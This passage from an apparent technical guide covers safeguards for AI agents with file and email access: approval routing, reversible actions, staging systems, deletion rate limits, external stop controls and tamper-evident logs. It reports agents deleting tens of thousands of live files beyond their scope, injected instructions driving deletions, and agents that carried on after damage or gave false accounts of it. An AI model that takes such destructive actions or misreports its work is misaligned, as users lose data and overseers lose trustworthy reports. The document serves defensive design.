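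It is best to give each decision to the approver that has the facts to make it and takes the least time and effort. Fixed rules should come first, because they can settle whether a copy is identical and whether the recipient is Dana, and persuasion can't change their results. A classifier can review the scripts and searches that the rules don't cover, preferably with a report of their effects. The user should get the few remaining questions together, with the evidence attached. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if those reviews are rare and show more than a line of code.

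If the user is away, the assistant should treat silence as a refusal. It can finish handling the identical copies, leave the second scan where it is and keep the question open until the user returns.

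## Making actions reversible, limited in number and traceable

People and classifiers both approve some actions they should have refused, so a design also has to limit the damage a wrong action can do. That damage depends largely on who can undo the action, for how long, and what they lose by doing so. If the assistant moves the wrong invoice to the trash, the user can put it back and lose nothing, but if it calls `unlink`, the user needs a backup and loses any changes made since the last one.

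### Undoing and compensating

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

When those conditions fail, it may still be possible to compensate, which means taking a further action that leads to an acceptable result. If the assistant sends Dana a false total, the user can send a correction, but Dana has already read the wrong figure and may have acted on it. Database researchers formalised compensation in 1987 with the saga, a long job divided into steps, each with a compensating step.

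| Action | Who can undo it | For how long | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file to the trash | The user | Until somebody empties the trash | Nothing |
| Overwrite a file that has saved versions | The user | Until the system discards the old version | Possibly later edits |
| Delete permanently, with a backup | Whoever can restore the backup | As long as the backup exists | Changes since the last backup |
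| Delete permanently, without a backup | Perhaps a recovery specialist | Until the disk reuses the space | Often everything |
| Save a draft | The user | Until it is sent | Nothing |
| Queue a message for later | The user | Until the delay ends | Nothing |
| Deliver a message | Nobody, though a correction may help | Not applicable | Control over who knows the contents |

Real tools are harder to classify this way than the table suggests. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, using five classes that run from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance and rated 148 tools. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Some of the disagreements were over whether to count the possibility that outsiders might see the action, and over who could carry out the recovery.

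Because labels are unreliable, the default for an unlabelled tool matters. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats an unknown tool as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs tool calls and compensates for them in reverse order, but treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. That default is dangerous for an assistant that can send email, because sending has no real compensation and the system would treat it as harmless.

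### Keeping the old state

The simplest measure is to move files to the trash instead of deleting them, as `gate_delete` does. The gate has to record each file's original name and folder, and the assistant must not be able to empty the trash. Moving files to the trash doesn't free disk space, so the user or a timer has to empty it eventually.

A snapshot can be used to recover overwritten files as well as deleted ones. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs write changed data to a new place and keep the old data for as long as a snapshot refers to it. But restoring a snapshot of the whole disk may also discard unrelated work the user has done since the snapshot was taken.

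Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with single files. In their tests, an agent edited a file, then somebody else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved original erased the later edit in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. A restore function should therefore check whether a file has changed since the assistant edited it.

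Git, which programmers often rely on for recovery, is not a safe backup. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains, it tracks only selected files and keeps their history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, that an agent can delete. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's own rewind function undoes only changes made with Claude Code's file-editing tools, so it can't bring back a file that a shell command deleted. It also skips linked files, and by default it discards a session's snapshots after about 30 days.

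A backup protects against the assistant only if the assistant can't reach it. It should be on another machine or under another account, and it should accept new versions without letting the user's computer delete old ones. A second disk in the same computer may not be enough, since the sandbox Jing tested blocked deletion on only one volume. A synchronised folder isn't enough, because it copies deletions too.

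Many users have no such backup. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reviews public reports of file misuse. Of those with an established outcome, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so the share of permanent losses may be lower in ordinary use.

### Staging changes and delaying messages

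Staging postpones the real change until somebody has checked it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent the disk as if its changes had already been made. It puts new contents in a separate store and keeps a table of whether each path now leads to a staged file, an original file or nothing. Deleting an invoice only marks its path as absent in the agent's view. The user then reviews the net changes, which only the user can commit or discard.

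The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code received a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage itself in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a deployment script deleted the source folder, but the original files were still intact, so the user could keep them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to notice than it would be in a large folder.

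Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, stage messages as well as files. Their system groups a whole task into a transaction:

1. Edits and deletions take place in a shadow copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox.
2. Software checks everything together, including whether a secret has found its way into a message and whether the number of deletions exceeds a threshold.
3. If the checks pass, the system applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

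In the invoice job, this would prevent Dana from receiving a summary of 37 deletions that the gate had rejected.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, all 45 caused the harmful effect. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle risks they didn't anticipate.

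Another test compared Cordon's rollback with Git's. After a failed step, Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences behind, and the task could not resume in any of 15 trials. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 trials, and Cordon's rollback worked in all 15. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, but only because Cordon does most of the processing beforehand. The whole cycle of failing, rolling back and checking took 179 milliseconds with Cordon, compared with 100 to 111 with Git.

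With delayed sending, the broker that holds the mail token keeps the finished message for a few minutes, shows it to the user, and sends it unless the user cancels. "Undo send" in mail programs generally works this way. A delay helps only if the user checks the message in time, so a message that carries an attachment to a new recipient should wait for approval, however long that takes.

### Research on undo for language-model agents

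Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for building assistants around undo. They argued that people find it easier to judge a result than to predict what a piece of code will do, so an assistant could act first and let the user check afterwards. For example, the software could save a local copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, such as their running example of sending a sensitive email to the wrong person, they proposed limiting the possible damage, for instance by letting the assistant read mail but not send it.

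*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that automate undoing. SagaLLM (2025) prepares compensating actions when it plans a workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent. The order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. For example, an assistant that created a folder and moved invoices into it has to move them out before removing the folder. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote systems and reports that users could recover from an agent's errors with little overhead.

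*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes rolling back an assistant's context, which software can always do, from reversing changes to the outside world, which it can do only in some cases. Rolling back only the context can cause new harm. If the harness rolls the context back to before the assistant emailed Dana, the assistant has no record of the message and may send it again. The harness therefore has to keep its list of sent messages, like the gate's list of used approvals, outside anything it rolls back.

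*Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested five systems that save and restore an agent's state, in 1,735 executions, and found that recovery often failed, partly because external effects went unrecorded. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, found that 27 dealt with rollback and none measured how well recovery worked. The tests by Waghmare and Sufi and by Chen and colleagues begin to measure this, but only in prepared scenarios.

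### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The developer later deleted the post, and all the news accounts rely on it, so nobody has independently confirmed the details.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analysed stock-options data, to be made on copies and not the working files. Ten went well, and the last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, called a mirror. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so Claude Code wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror.

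The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another location on the computer, in this case the live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script guarded against following symbolic links but not junctions, so it followed the junctions and deleted what it found there. One of the TechRadar articles instead describes protection that covered the junctions but not the folders below them. In either case, the script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, when it was meant to delete only the 7,332 in the mirror.

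The deletions included most of the project's `.git` folder. Git's index survived and listed 7,221 paths, but the script had deleted the stored contents it referred to. The developer had no remote copy. Claude Code itself then reported the damage in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

This looks like a mistake with no attacker involved. A sandbox with read-only access to the live project would have prevented it. A remote copy of the repository would have saved everything the developer had uploaded to it. A staging system would have shown 55,550 pending deletions when the developer expected 7,332.

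### What a rate limit buys and costs

A rate limit caps how many actions an assistant can take in a given time. The live files disappeared at about 468 a second. With a limit of 20 deletions a minute, spaced evenly, the system would have allowed about 34 in the same 103 seconds. If it had instead stopped to ask the developer after 20 deletions, it would have allowed only those 20, all in the first fraction of a second.

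The limit has to count files, because the whole loss came from running one script, which a limit on tool calls would have counted as a single action. The counting should therefore happen in a deletion broker, a staging system or the file system itself. The count should include overwritten files and every file inside a moved folder.

With a limit of 20 deletions a minute, the invoice job would take about two minutes, which few users would mind. Clearing the old mirror properly would have taken just over six hours. A user who often does such work would soon raise the limit or switch it off.

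The limit also does little against a patient attacker. At 20 deletions a minute, an injected instruction could make the assistant delete the 1,240 files in Downloads in 62 minutes and all 84,000 of the user's files in 70 hours. A second limit, such as 100 deletions a day, would slow this down, but an attacker who wants to destroy one particular contract needs only one deletion. Similarly, a single email can carry the user's most valuable file.

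A limit on deletions works better when it depends on the job. Once a plan is approved, the gate has a list of the files to delete, whether 37 or 7,332, and can allow those deletions at full speed. A general rate limit then applies only to deletions outside an approved list, so it can be low without slowing approved work. It is most useful against runaway scripts and misjudged scope, because neither involves a deliberate attempt to stay below the limit.

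### Stopping the assistant from outside

A user who notices something wrong needs a way to stop the assistant that, unlike Summer Yue's typed orders, doesn't depend on the model reading a message. A proper stop control would do four things:

1. It sets a flag that the gate and brokers check before every action, so that they refuse anything new.
2. It ends every process the assistant started, including scripts running in the background, which may outlive the harness.
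3. It cancels messages in the outbox and withdraws the mail token.
4. It leaves the assistant stopped until the user restarts it.

The stop control should work from a phone, and the assistant must not be able to clear the stop flag. Interrupting a job halfway can leave some files moved and others not, so stopping works best when changes are staged and the user can discard them.

Exceeding the rate limit on deletions should stop the assistant automatically, because a person often reacts too slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what happened when developer Sebastien Guillemot's assistant tested a clean-up script. The test correctly identified his home directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late.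 He recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources, but he had no daily backup. At 468 files a second, a user who took ten seconds to react would lose about 4,700 files.

### What a useful log records

After an incident, the user needs to find out what happened and what to restore. The assistant's own account isn't enough. In the reports of file misuse where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account. The gate should write the log from its own records, with an entry like this for each action:

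```
request    "delete the duplicate invoices in Downloads
           and email Dana a summary"
influence  read before acting: list of Downloads,
           invoice-0412.pdf, invoice-0412 (1).pdf
action     move_to_trash, Downloads, invoice-0412 (1).pdf,
           file number 88123, hash 9f3c...
approval   user, batch of 37, 14:02:11
result     in trash as item 5107, 14:02:13
previous   hash of the entry before this one
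```

The influence line in the log lists everything the model had read before the action, since any of it could have affected the action. If an email from a stranger appears there before an unexpected deletion, the user knows where to look first. The gate should write one record before it acts and another afterwards, so that a crash in between leaves a trace. The log needn't contain the full text of messages and files, and including it would create another store of private data to protect.

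The assistant must not be able to alter the log. The simplest way to prevent this is to send each entry to a separate account or machine that only accepts additions. A hash chain also makes changes detectable. Each entry's hash h covers its own record r and the previous hash, so hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ). Changing an old record therefore invalidates its hash and every later one. Somebody who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain, so the system must keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

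Logs can also lose entries without tampering. When Jing had two processes write to the log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight processes 31.32% did. Locking the file during each write eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when reading the log, so a separate check has to count them. Without that check, an investigator could take a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

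### A confidential file already sent

Suppose the assistant attached the user's tax return to the copy that went to the stranger's address. The user still has the original, so no file needs restoring. Deleting the message from the sent folder or rolling back the assistant does not remove the stranger's copy. Waghmare and Sufi's third condition has therefore failed. They classify deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible even if somebody can delete the stored message.

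Once a file has been emailed to a stranger, the user's options depend on its contents. If it held a password or an access key, the user can replace it, which is an effective remedy if the old one stops working before the stranger uses it. A bank can likewise replace a card number. An income history or medical diagnosis can't be replaced, so the user can only ask the recipient to delete the file, warn anyone affected and watch for fraud. The log helps because it records exactly which file went to which address and when.

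Designers can make emailing a file partly reversible by having the assistant send a link instead of an attachment. The user can then withdraw access, and the file server's records may show whether anybody opened the file first. Withdrawing access does not remove copies that have already been downloaded. *Parallax* (2026) saves the state of files before every destructive action, but acknowledges that some external actions cannot be undone and recommends human approval for them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires explicit authorisation for actions whose effects cannot be compensated for. Confidential files therefore have to be protected before they are sent, through narrow read access, fixed recipients and a check of the finished message.
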